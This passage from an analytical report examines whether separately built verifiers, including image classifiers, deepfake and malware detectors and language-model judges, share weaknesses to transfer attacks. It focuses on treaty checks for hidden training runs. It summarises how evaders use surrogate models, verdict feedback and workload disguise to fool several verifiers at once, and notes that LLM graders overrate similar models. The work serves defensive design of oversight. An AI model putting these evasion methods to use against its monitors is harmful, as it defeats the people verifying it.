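A transfer rate means little without the size of the change made to the input. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the usual limit of 16 brightness levels can exaggerate transfer when any wrong answer counts as a success. A change that large may damage the picture enough to confuse many models that share no particular weakness. They recommend a limit of 4 levels, using only inputs that every system got right before the change. They also suggest testing at 16 levels whether the change produces a wrong label chosen in advance, because damage alone seldom produces a particular answer.

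Transfer can remain high under the stricter limit. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested purifiers, which try to clean an image before a classifier processes it. With changes of at most 4 levels, examples made using one purifier defeated others 80.4% of the time on average. However, all the purifiers fed the same classifier, so the systems were less separate than verifiers built by different parties would be.

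Image tests limit how much an attacker can change pixel brightness, but an evader faces no such limit. Transfer rates from those tests therefore cannot be applied to verification unless we know how much an evader can change before the violation stops being worthwhile.

A low transfer rate can mean that two models have different weaknesses, or just that the target is hard to fool. If a direct attack on the target succeeds only 40% of the time, a transfer rate of 20% is half of what the attacker could achieve with full access. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the transfer rate by the success rate of the direct attack.

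The choice of surrogate model can matter as much as the choice of attack. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), surrogates trained to resist adversarial examples produced examples that transferred better than those from ordinary surrogates. Tests that use only undefended surrogates may therefore underestimate the risk. According to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR10 and by 2.15 on ImageNet.

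Transfer also depends on what the surrogate and target have in common. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) separates four cases by whether the two models share training data, architecture, both or neither. Verifiers from rival states would probably come closest to sharing neither, so a test in which both models learned from the same data might overstate the risk of such verifiers failing together.

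Most transfer rates are also based on one attempt per input. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as a success if any of several sources and attacks produced a version that fooled the target. By that measure, the average rate rose to 64%, even without surrogates that shared the target's exact architecture or its full training data. To reach that rate, an evader would have to try the different versions or know which would work. Trying them is risky in verification because one failed attempt may expose the violation.

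A long violation may also have to pass many checks. If an evader has a 90% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, the chance of passing 30 in a row is about 4%. If an input that passes once tends to keep passing, the chance is much higher. A transfer rate for single inputs does not show which case is more realistic.

Feedback from the target can raise the success rate further. With a neural network as the surrogate, Papernot and colleagues fooled Amazon's model 87% of the time after 800 queries and 97% after 6,400. They used only the labels it returned, not its confidence scores. A party under inspection would receive the same kind of information each time it learned a verdict. Inspectors could withhold or delay verdicts to make a surrogate harder to train, but an honest party needs to know the verdict to answer a false accusation.

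## Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Knowing why verifiers fail together would help the parties to an agreement choose a remedy. If adversarial examples exploit accidents of training, such as quirks a network memorised from its training examples, then more careful training should remove those accidents, and models from separate teams should have different ones. If adversarial examples instead exploit patterns that really help to classify the data, any model trained to be accurate will tend to learn those patterns, whichever team builds it.

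### Learning from mislabelled photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that useful patterns cause much of the weakness. They define a feature as any number that a model can calculate from an input, such as how furry an animal looks. Suppose there are two categories, with the label *y* equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other, and a feature *f* that averages zero. The feature is useful if

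E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

which means that it tends to be positive for one category and negative for the other. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every input:

E[min_δ *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label, but a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model learns whatever predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see.

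To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. They altered each training photograph slightly, until the network assigned it to the next category in a fixed order. Cats became deer, for example.
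3. They labelled each altered photograph with its new category. A person would still see a cat and think the label was a mistake.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and tested it on normal ones with correct labels.

The new network classified 43.7% of the normal photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. To a person, the training images labelled "deer" looked like cats. The network could recognise real deer only because the small changes in step 2 had added patterns that real deer also have. If those changes had only exploited quirks of the original network, the new one would have learned nothing from them about normal photographs.

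| Training set for the new network | Correct on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Correct on normal ImageNet animals (nine groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The scores for random categories are higher but are weaker evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that an attack can also add a trace of a robust feature. When the labels are random, nothing contradicts that trace, so the new network may learn from it. When the labels follow a fixed order, the visible features consistently point to the wrong category, and a faint trace can't outweigh them.

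Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment, making the altered photographs with a network trained to resist small changes. The new network scored 5.8% on normal photographs with their correct labels, but 65.5% with the shifted labels, which counted "deer" as the right answer for a cat. It had learned from the visible content of the photographs, presumably because changes made against a resistant network contain few non-robust features.

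If models share weaknesses because they learn the same non-robust features, then models that learn these features more easily should also be easier to fool with adversarial examples made against another model. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network architectures on the mislabelled set they had made with the ResNet-50. The architectures that scored better on normal photographs were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made against the ResNet-50. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if transfer is unrelated to useful patterns.

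One remedy would be to change the training data. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 photographs to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attack, then trained an ordinary network on the rebuilt photographs. Under a small attack, it classified 48.2% of test photographs correctly, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the originals. Its accuracy on normal photographs fell from 95.3% to 85.4%. Removing useful patterns from a verifier's training data in the same way would probably make it miss more ordinary violations or wrongly flag more honest parties.

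### Weaknesses that belong to one model

Some adversarial examples do exploit accidents. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make examples that fool one network and no other. He trained a target network on CIFAR-10, and ten more that differed from it only in their random starting values. He then searched for changes that made the target give a chosen wrong label while the other ten kept giving the right one. In symbols, the search minimised

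*L*(*f*, *x* + δ, wrong label) + average over *i* of *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x* + δ, right label)

where *f* is the target, the *f*ᵢ are the other ten networks, and *L* is the error measured against the label given. Finally, he trained another network that had played no part in the search and tested the examples on it.

| Attack | Fooled the target | Produced the same wrong label in the new network |
|---|---|---|
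| Standard, with a limit on each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's, with the same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with a limit on the total change | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's, with the same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran also repeated the experiment with mislabelled photographs, using his own examples. Networks trained on standard adversarial examples scored 23.7% or 33.2% on normal photographs, depending on the limit. Networks trained on his scored less than 3%, so his examples evidently contained almost nothing useful to learn.

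Nakkiran showed how such accidents can arise with a task that has no subtle patterns. The images are black or white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier could tolerate a change of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of their labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer on almost any test image. A network that had gone through the training set only once did not have this weakness, so the cause was memorising the wrong labels.

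These results show that some adversarial examples don't come from useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed otherwise. Engstrom and colleagues argue that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between features and transfer, because a new network learned nothing from them and was not fooled by them either. They seem to be right. Redundancy works well against weaknesses that don't come from useful features, since a second verifier is unlikely to share them.

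An evader has no reason to use only accidental weaknesses. The standard attacks transferred without any special effort, and Nakkiran had to suppress transfer deliberately to produce examples that rarely did. The difficulty function, which gives the probability that an example fools a newly trained network of this kind, averaged below 0.02 for his examples and between about 0.5 and 0.8 for the standard ones.

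The standard rates of 52.1% and 82.5% are far above the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues found when they tried to transfer a chosen label between ImageNet networks. Nakkiran's networks were an easy case for transfer because they shared an architecture and a training set and had only ten possible labels.

### How many directions fool both models

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, studied the same problem geometrically. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so a change to it is a direction in a space of 784 dimensions. The more of these directions lead each model to an error, the more likely two models are to have some in common.

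To count the directions for one image, Tramèr and colleagues looked for perpendicular changes that each raise the model's loss by at least γ, the amount needed to cause an error. No change may be longer than ε, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If *g* is the gradient of the loss, a small change *r* raises the loss by about *r* · *g*. The largest possible rise is ε‖*g*‖, from moving straight along the gradient. The number of perpendicular changes that achieve γ is then at most

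*k* = (ε‖*g*‖ / γ)²

rounded down, and never more than the number of pixels. This is because the squared cosines between *g* and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and each direction needs a squared cosine of at least (γ / ε‖*g*‖)². If the best change raises the loss by five times the amount needed, for example, there is room for 25 directions.

Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions that fooled one simple network at ε = 5, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the simple network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. Two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, shared fewer directions. An average of 15 fooled one network and only about 2 of those also fooled the other, although random mixtures still fooled the other 63% of the time.

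However, a change of length 5 is large. One of the models in the study changed its answer when a digit was moved only about 4 units towards the nearest example of a different digit. By the formula, halving ε would leave a quarter as many directions, so the overlap for subtle changes is probably much smaller.

*PubDef* (2023) looked for a similar structure in colour photographs. For each of three CIFAR-10 images, it compared 264 adversarial examples made with various source models. It found some evidence that the changes lay along a few main directions when the source models had been trained against attacks. Three images are too few to show how common this is.

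Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far they had to move an image before each model changed its answer. Most pairs of models changed their answers at nearly the same distance. For an undefended network, the average distance was 1.64 units in the direction of an attack. The distance for another undefended network differed by 0.32 on average, and the distance for a network trained to resist attack differed by 0.63. An attacker who moves an image somewhat further than necessary to fool the source model will therefore often fool the target too. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw much more transfer after enlarging their changes. It also means that limits on what an evader can alter may protect a group of verifiers more than small differences between the models do.

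An attacker may not need a surrogate. To disguise 3s as 7s and 7s as 3s, Tramèr and colleagues shifted every image along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. They calculated the direction of the shift from the images alone, but the shifted images fooled several kinds of model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

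The same method worked against Android malware detectors that used 1,000 yes-or-no features. A linear model and a neural network both started above 94% accuracy, and altering fewer than ten features on average reduced them to 65% and 72% respectively. However, the researchers changed the features directly, without building working apps that had them. An evader who knew the average chip readings for training and for permitted work could try to shift the training readings towards the permitted ones, but the disguised workload would still have to train a model.

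### Two accurate models with different weaknesses

Transfer is not inevitable, even between models that are both accurate and easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear model, which adds up weighted pixels, and a quadratic model, which can also multiply pairs of pixels. Both distinguished 3s from 7s with more than 98% accuracy, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

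The researchers then added a clue to the data by giving two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. Neither pixel alone distinguishes the digits, so the linear model could not use the clue and kept relying on the digit's shape. The quadratic model could multiply the two pixels and identify the digit from the sign of the product. After retraining, changes to the rest of the image still fooled the linear model but not the quadratic one, while changing whether the two signs matched fooled only the quadratic model.

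This is an artificial case, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether real data ever behaves this way. They also point out that an attacker can fool both models by making both changes. A low transfer rate would therefore protect two verifiers against an evader who has a surrogate for only one of them. It would protect them much less against an evader who has a surrogate for each, unless the two changes interfere with each other or making both is more than the evader can manage.

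### Aligned gradients

A short calculation shows what determines transfer when changes are small. Let *L*ₛ be the loss of the source model and *L*ₜ the loss of the target. For a small change δ,

*L*ₜ(*x* + δ) ≈ *L*ₜ(*x*) + δ · ∇*L*ₜ(*x*)

An attacker who can see only the source, and can make changes of length at most ε, will move along the source's gradient:

δ = ε ∇*L*ₛ / ‖∇*L*ₛ‖

Substituting this into the first equation gives

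rise in the target's loss ≈ ε ‖∇*L*ₜ‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the target would have a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the share of the direct attack's effect that transfers. If it is 0.25, the attacker needs a change four times as long to have the same effect. A random direction in 784 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 1/28, or 0.04, which is why random noise of the same size does so little.

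In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues tested this account on handwritten digits, photographs of faces and Android malware. Their models ranged from logistic regression to random forests and neural networks, and they varied how strongly training penalised complexity. As the formula implies, attacks were more successful when the surrogate's gradient was better aligned with the target's, and targets with larger gradients were easier to fool.

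They also found that simple surrogates usually produced better attacks than complex ones, which the formula does not account for. The loss of a complex model tends to have many small peaks, and an attack that climbs one of them may find a point that fools only that model. An evader may therefore not need a surrogate as sophisticated as the verifier.

Each part of the formula suggests a different remedy. Penalising complexity during training can shrink a verifier's gradient, which makes the verifier harder to fool both directly and by transfer. Some training methods aim to reduce the cosine between two verifiers' gradients, which protects them only as a group.

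But two models with a low cosine can still share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues describe defences that distort a model's gradient but leave it wrong on almost the same inputs as before. Inspectors who compared only gradients might conclude that two verifiers had different weaknesses, even though an attack made on a third model would fool both. The formula also becomes unreliable for large changes. It does not apply directly to a random forest, such as Rahman and Tajdari's workload classifier, because a forest's output changes in steps and so has no useful gradient. Demontis and colleagues note that an attacker can get round this by using a surrogate that has one.

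Gradient alignment describes how an attack transfers but does not explain why the gradients of separately trained models align. Shared features could be one reason. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the directions Tramèr and colleagues found in common between models correspond to non-robust features that the models use in similar ways. If so, the three explanations are compatible, because two models learn the same patterns from the data, their gradients align as a result, and the same directions lead to errors in both.

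### Models trained to resist attack

If non-robust features fully explained transfer, training models to ignore them should reduce it. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains a model on examples altered to fool it. *Defense That Attacks* tested how this affects transfer between ImageNet models. The experiment used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger models as targets, each in ordinary and adversarially trained versions. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 photographs, so a lower figure means more attacks succeeded.

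| Photographs | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Altered to fool ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Altered to fool adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks made with ordinary surrogates reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by only 16 percentage points, compared with 45 for ordinary targets, as the feature explanation predicts. But when the surrogates were also adversarially trained, the accuracy of the adversarially trained targets fell by 51 points. If every party trained its verifier this way, an evader could train a surrogate the same way and remove most of the benefit.

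*Defense That Attacks* explains this by the patterns the models rely on. In a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary network relied more on the texture of the feathers and on parts of the background. Different models are more likely to learn the same general shape than the same details of texture, so an attack on the shape should transfer better. Pictures like this one illustrate the idea but do not test it.

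An earlier study found that robust models make better surrogates, whether the attack aims to cause any error or to produce a chosen label. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives a somewhat different explanation: ordinary networks respond to small patterns that usually accompany larger, recognisable ones, so an attack on the larger patterns might also disturb the small ones.

The models in *Defense That Attacks* were trained against changes of up to 2 brightness levels, but the attacks used changes of up to 16. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so some of the apparent transfer may be ordinary damage to the picture, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn about at the 16-level limit. There were also exceptions among closely related models. Attacks made with an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5%, while attacks made with an adversarially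 trained DenseNet121 reduced it only to 12%.

Even so, the experiment suggests that removing non-robust features does not remove shared weaknesses. Models that ignore non-robust features still share robust ones, and an evader who can make larger changes can attack those instead.

### What a new builder leaves unchanged

Suppose two companies independently build classifiers to detect hidden training runs, but both use the same chip readings, from similar workloads with the same labels. The patterns that best separate training from permitted work will be useful to both classifiers, so a disguise that removes those patterns may get past both.

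Having separate companies build the verifiers would still remove some shared errors, such as bugs in common code and the accidental weaknesses that Nakkiran exploited. The amount of overlap also varies, as Tramèr and colleagues' convolutional networks show. But if models share weaknesses because they learn the same useful patterns from the same task, using different companies won't reduce the overlap much on its own.

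Tramèr and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which two models use separate parts of each input, so an attack designed specifically for one should not affect the other. But the researchers expect that an attacker could train a surrogate model on the complete input and use it to make examples that fool both.

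## Which differences between models reduce shared failure

Besides requiring different builders, the parties to an agreement could require verifiers to use different architectures, start from different existing models or learn from different data. It is hard to tell from real products which requirement helps most, because two products usually differ in all these ways at once. Mamede and colleagues avoided this problem by building their own detectors and comparing pairs that differed in known ways.

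Their detectors look for deepfakes, pictures of people that AI has altered or invented. The attacker wants a fake to pass as genuine.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

The researchers combined three choices in every possible way, which gave 60 detectors:

- **Backbone**, the network design that processes the picture. Three were convolutional networks and three were transformers.
- **Pretraining**, what the network learned before it saw any deepfakes. Half the detectors had learned to classify the everyday photographs of ImageNet, and half had learned to recognise faces.
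- **Training data**, the fakes each detector learned from. Four sets each held one kind of fake: swapped faces, faces with transferred expressions, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces. A fifth set held all four kinds.

They then altered 2,000 fakes to fool each detector in turn, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. One attack, AutoAttack, combines several existing methods. The other, CW-EOT, searches for a change that still works after small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. Both attacks fooled their target detector more than 99% of the time on average, so a failure to fool the source detector doesn't explain low transfer.

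Any of the 60 detectors can be the source and any other the target, which makes 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack. The average transfer rate across these pairs was 7.21% with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT.

To isolate the effect of the backbone, the researchers held the pretraining and training data of both source and target fixed. They compared pairs that shared a backbone with pairs that did not, then averaged the difference over all possible settings. They treated the other factors the same way. The table gives the rise in the transfer rate, in percentage points, when source and target share each factor, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

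| Shared factor | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Architecture family (both convolutional or both transformers) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

The comparison of architecture families excludes pairs with the same backbone, so it shows the effect of sharing a family when the exact designs differ. The comparison of training data excludes detectors trained on all four kinds of fake.

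Attacks are more likely to transfer between verifiers that share a backbone, pretraining or training data, but which factor matters most depends on the attack. Requiring different backbones would help most against AutoAttack, while different pretraining or training data would help more against CW-EOT. Since the parties can't know which attack an evader will use, they would do better to vary all three. Requiring a transformer alongside a convolutional network would add fairly little once the exact designs differ.

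Pretraining is the factor that different builders are most likely to share by accident. Two companies that never communicate might both start from a network trained on ImageNet. In the experiment by Mamede and colleagues, the average transfer rate with CW-EOT was 27% to 33% between deepfake detectors with the same kind of pretraining and 6% to 12% between detectors with different kinds. Even with the same kind of pretraining, detectors with different backbones could not share pretrained weights. They had only learned the same task from the same images. The researchers suggest that later training on deepfakes does not erase the sensitivities a network picks up in pretraining. Some of the gap in transfer rates may have other causes, because they also used different learning rates for the two groups and mostly scaled the pixel values differently.

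Overlapping training data didn't always lead to high transfer. The training set for the detectors trained on all four kinds of fake included every picture used to train the single-kind detectors. With the CW-EOT attack, transfer between these two groups was 24% to 34% for three of the kinds, but only 13% to 14% for edited faces.

The researchers also tested whether some kinds of detector made better surrogates, comparing transformers with convolutional networks, the two kinds of pretraining, and broad training data with narrow. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. An evader therefore seems to gain more from matching the target than from using any particular kind of surrogate.

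### How far the deepfake results reach

One team trained all 60 detectors, using the same genuine pictures and the same procedure for setting thresholds. The experiment therefore can't show what effect a different builder has beyond differences in backbone, pretraining and training data. The team also trained each detector only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs with identical settings. The main pattern still held when the researchers left out any one backbone or training set.

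Many of the detectors also did poorly on unfamiliar pictures. A detector can be scored by how often it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine picture, where guessing scores 50%. Detectors trained on one kind of fake averaged 93.1% on that kind. All 60 detectors together averaged 75.3% on a mixture of all four kinds, and 62.6% when the genuine pictures also came from a different collection. The attacks used all four kinds, so most detectors faced fakes unlike those they were trained on. The transfer rate also includes fakes that the target barely caught, which need only a small change to escape detection, so transfer between more capable detectors might be lower.

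An attacker with several surrogates might do much better than the averages suggest. When Mamede and colleagues used the most successful version of each picture from the 59 other detectors, the average success rate was 96.37%. The rate fell to 64.48% when they excluded sources that had the target's exact backbone or had been trained on all the fakes used to train the target. With those sources excluded, CW-EOT alone reached 62.59% and AutoAttack alone reached 29.71%.

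The 64.48% is an upper bound for these sources and attacks, because it counts only the best version of each picture, chosen using the target's verdicts. Some of the remaining surrogates shared the target's pretraining, which appears from the table to be a large advantage, so excluding those too would probably lower the bound. A stronger attack could raise it. Liu and colleagues' method of attacking several surrogates at once, for example, might achieve part of the gain without feedback from the target.

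### Antivirus products from different companies

Antivirus software comes closer to the arrangement a treaty might use, because competing companies build the products with their own engineers and data. Researchers have tested whether files altered to fool one openly available classifier also get past commercial products, with quite different results.

In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) altered 200 malicious Windows programs without changing what the programs do. They chose the alterations to fool a classifier that uses decision trees to score a file on 2,381 features. They submitted the original and altered files to VirusTotal, a website that ran about 70 antivirus engines on each one. On average, 46.6 engines flagged an original file and 34.5 flagged an altered one.

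Detection fell for all nine leading products examined separately, but by very different amounts. One product's detection rate dropped from 93.5% to 30.5%, while another's fell only from 83.5% to 73%.

Not all of this drop is due to transfer. When Demetrio and colleagues added random material to the same programs, the average number of engines that flagged them fell to 40.8, a drop nearly half as large as the full one. The random additions were only 50 kilobytes, while those optimised in the same way for the paper's other experiments averaged between about 350 kilobytes and 1.2 megabytes. Some of the remaining difference may therefore come from the amount of material added.

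*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) reports much lower rates in a similar test. The researchers trained a program by trial and error to choose alterations that fooled a decision-tree classifier of the same type. They compared it with a tool from *MAB-Malware* (2020) and with random choices from the same list of alterations. The table shows the share of files that got past each detector, excluding files that the detector had missed before alteration.

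| How the alterations were chosen | Classifier under attack | Neural network that reads raw bytes | Eight leading antivirus products, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained program | 53.84% | 11.41% | 2.31% |
| MAB-Malware tool | 76.12% | 60.1% | 2.61% |
| Random choice | 36.88% | 7.65% | 11.65% |

The two optimised attacks beat random choice against both open classifiers but did far worse against the commercial products. They evidently relied on weaknesses that the products did not share. But random alterations still got past one of the products 34.48% of the time, so low transfer from one surrogate does not show that a detector is hard to evade.

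The engines Demetrio and colleagues tested lost about 26% of their detections, roughly ten times the rate at which optimised files got past the eight products. The two tests used different alterations, files and products, so no single cause can explain the gap. One possible cause is a difference in what the products examine. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that the worst-affected products may rely partly on learned classifiers that, like the one under attack, examine a file without running it. *MAB-Malware* also reports relatively high transfer between two commercial products that use machine learning and give weight to the same property of a file.

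A more recent experiment, *REPLICANT* (2026), used different kinds of classifier for the surrogate and the target but kept the features the same. Altered files got past the target 44.7% of the time within twenty attempts. The rate was 87.4% when the attacker instead reused the learned method of choosing alterations and adapted it to each target's responses. A different kind of classifier may therefore add less protection than expected if it uses the same features.

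Other results on malware detectors also vary. In *URET* (2023), the average detection rate of a set of VirusTotal engines fell from 82% to 58% on 38 altered files, and one engine flagged only 6% of them. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) reports that an attack on one detector does not generally transfer to another, and concludes that a file altered to fool one model will not get past a group. The other tests support a weaker claim. On average, half the engines still flagged Demetrio and colleagues' altered files, so rejecting any file flagged by at least one engine would have caught most of them, perhaps all, but the average doesn't show whether any file got past every engine.

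These tests also don't isolate the effect of separate training. Many antivirus engines look for known signatures, either alongside learned models or instead of them. Part of the protection may come from checks that no model learned, in which case a group of purely trained verifiers would be less protected.

### Language models from different companies

A language model could serve as a verifier by reading code, logs or training records and reporting anything that breaks the rules. Several companies build capable models, so researchers can give them all the same questions and test whether having different builders reduces shared failure.

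In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They then used regression to estimate how this rate changes with the models' characteristics. The last three rows of the table give those changes in percentage points, and the final row combines the separate estimates for each model's accuracy.

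| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Change if both come from the same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Change if both have the same base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

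Pairs of models agreed on wrong answers 27 to 30 percentage points more often than they would by guessing at random. Choosing models from different companies reduces this excess by only 2 to 7 points. On HELM, any benefit from using a second company would disappear if the parties also chose much more accurate models, as they would want to.

Models from different companies may also have an undisclosed connection. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

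Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and good models may choose them for the same reasons people do. If the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will also agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and does not account for how hard each question is.

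### Correcting for chance

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, it is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own stated probabilities. The measure averages this over all questions. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. If the models give the right answer with average probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *k* options, then

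*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both happen to pick the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a κ of 1 means they agree completely.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer to 80% of the questions. Unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65.3%, of the questions. So κ = (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42, which means the models' agreement is 42% of the way from chance to complete agreement.

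Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both sets of questions, κ rose with accuracy, so more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes, even after the correction.

This result, like Eckhardt and Lee's calculation, partly depends on some questions being harder than others for every model, because *c*_exp treats all questions as equally hard. But similarity was only slightly higher on the harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. They also suggest that switching to an unusual architecture may not be enough to restore diversity.

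A model tends to grade another too leniently when the two make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. This overrated models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A language model checking code written by a similar model may likewise approve an error it would have made itself.

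### Choosing by measured errors

Newer experiments also suggest that a model's name is an unreliable guide to which models share its errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Google's Gemma model and the larger of two Qwen models had more similar errors than any other pair of different models tested, including the two Qwen models. Adding an auditor from the Gemma family did not reduce shared errors. Of six set-ups, the one whose errors overlapped least with the original judge's improved on that judge by 10 percentage points, while the one with the most overlap improved on it by 3. The useful difference came from pairing a model reluctant to commit itself with a decisive one. Six set-ups are too few to establish a rule, but the example suggests that the parties could find useful differences within a single company's models.

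Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite the findings of Kim's and Goel's teams as evidence that models from different providers need not be independent. If so, counting providers overstates diversity. In their own experiment, Tieman and Markou look for a better guide by testing whether patterns in the text that models write can predict which pairs will fail together, but they do not test provider counts.

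They collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared them with a file compressor. If *C*(*x*) is the size of text *x* after compression and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}

The distance is small when the compressor can use patterns in one text to shorten the other. The researchers repeated the calculation with each answer's bytes in random order, then used the results to remove the part of the distance due only to how often each byte appeared.

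They measured shared failure separately, on ten sets of questions with definite answers. Among the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, they counted those on which both gave the same wrong answer. For each question, they estimated chance agreement from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer as one another. Unlike Kim and colleagues' baseline, this corrects for wrong answers that many models tend to choose.

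Shared failure above chance averaged 0.167 among the model pairs whose text was most alike and 0.086 among the fifth of pairs whose text was most different. It barely varied with similarity in meaning, averaging 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. After controlling for capability and meaning, the rank correlation between compression distance (a measure of how much texts differ) and shared failure averaged −0.216. It was negative on all ten sets of questions, but clearly different from zero on only four.

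Comparing ordinary text may help find verifiers that fail together less often, but the effect is modest. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether selecting models this way produces a better group.

Other studies have measured very little diversity among language models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimated that a 32-model panel was equivalent to about two independent votes on three language tasks. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used questions with no single right answer. It found that sixteen models gave the equivalent of 1.69 distinct answers, compared with 1.43 for one model run sixteen times.

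The error correlation reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is weak evidence that models share a bias. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and concluded that the three behave like a single oracle with some noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even independent forecasts can have highly correlated errors. For example, if two forecasters guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on events that happen half the time, their errors will have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

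### Ordinary errors and deliberate attacks

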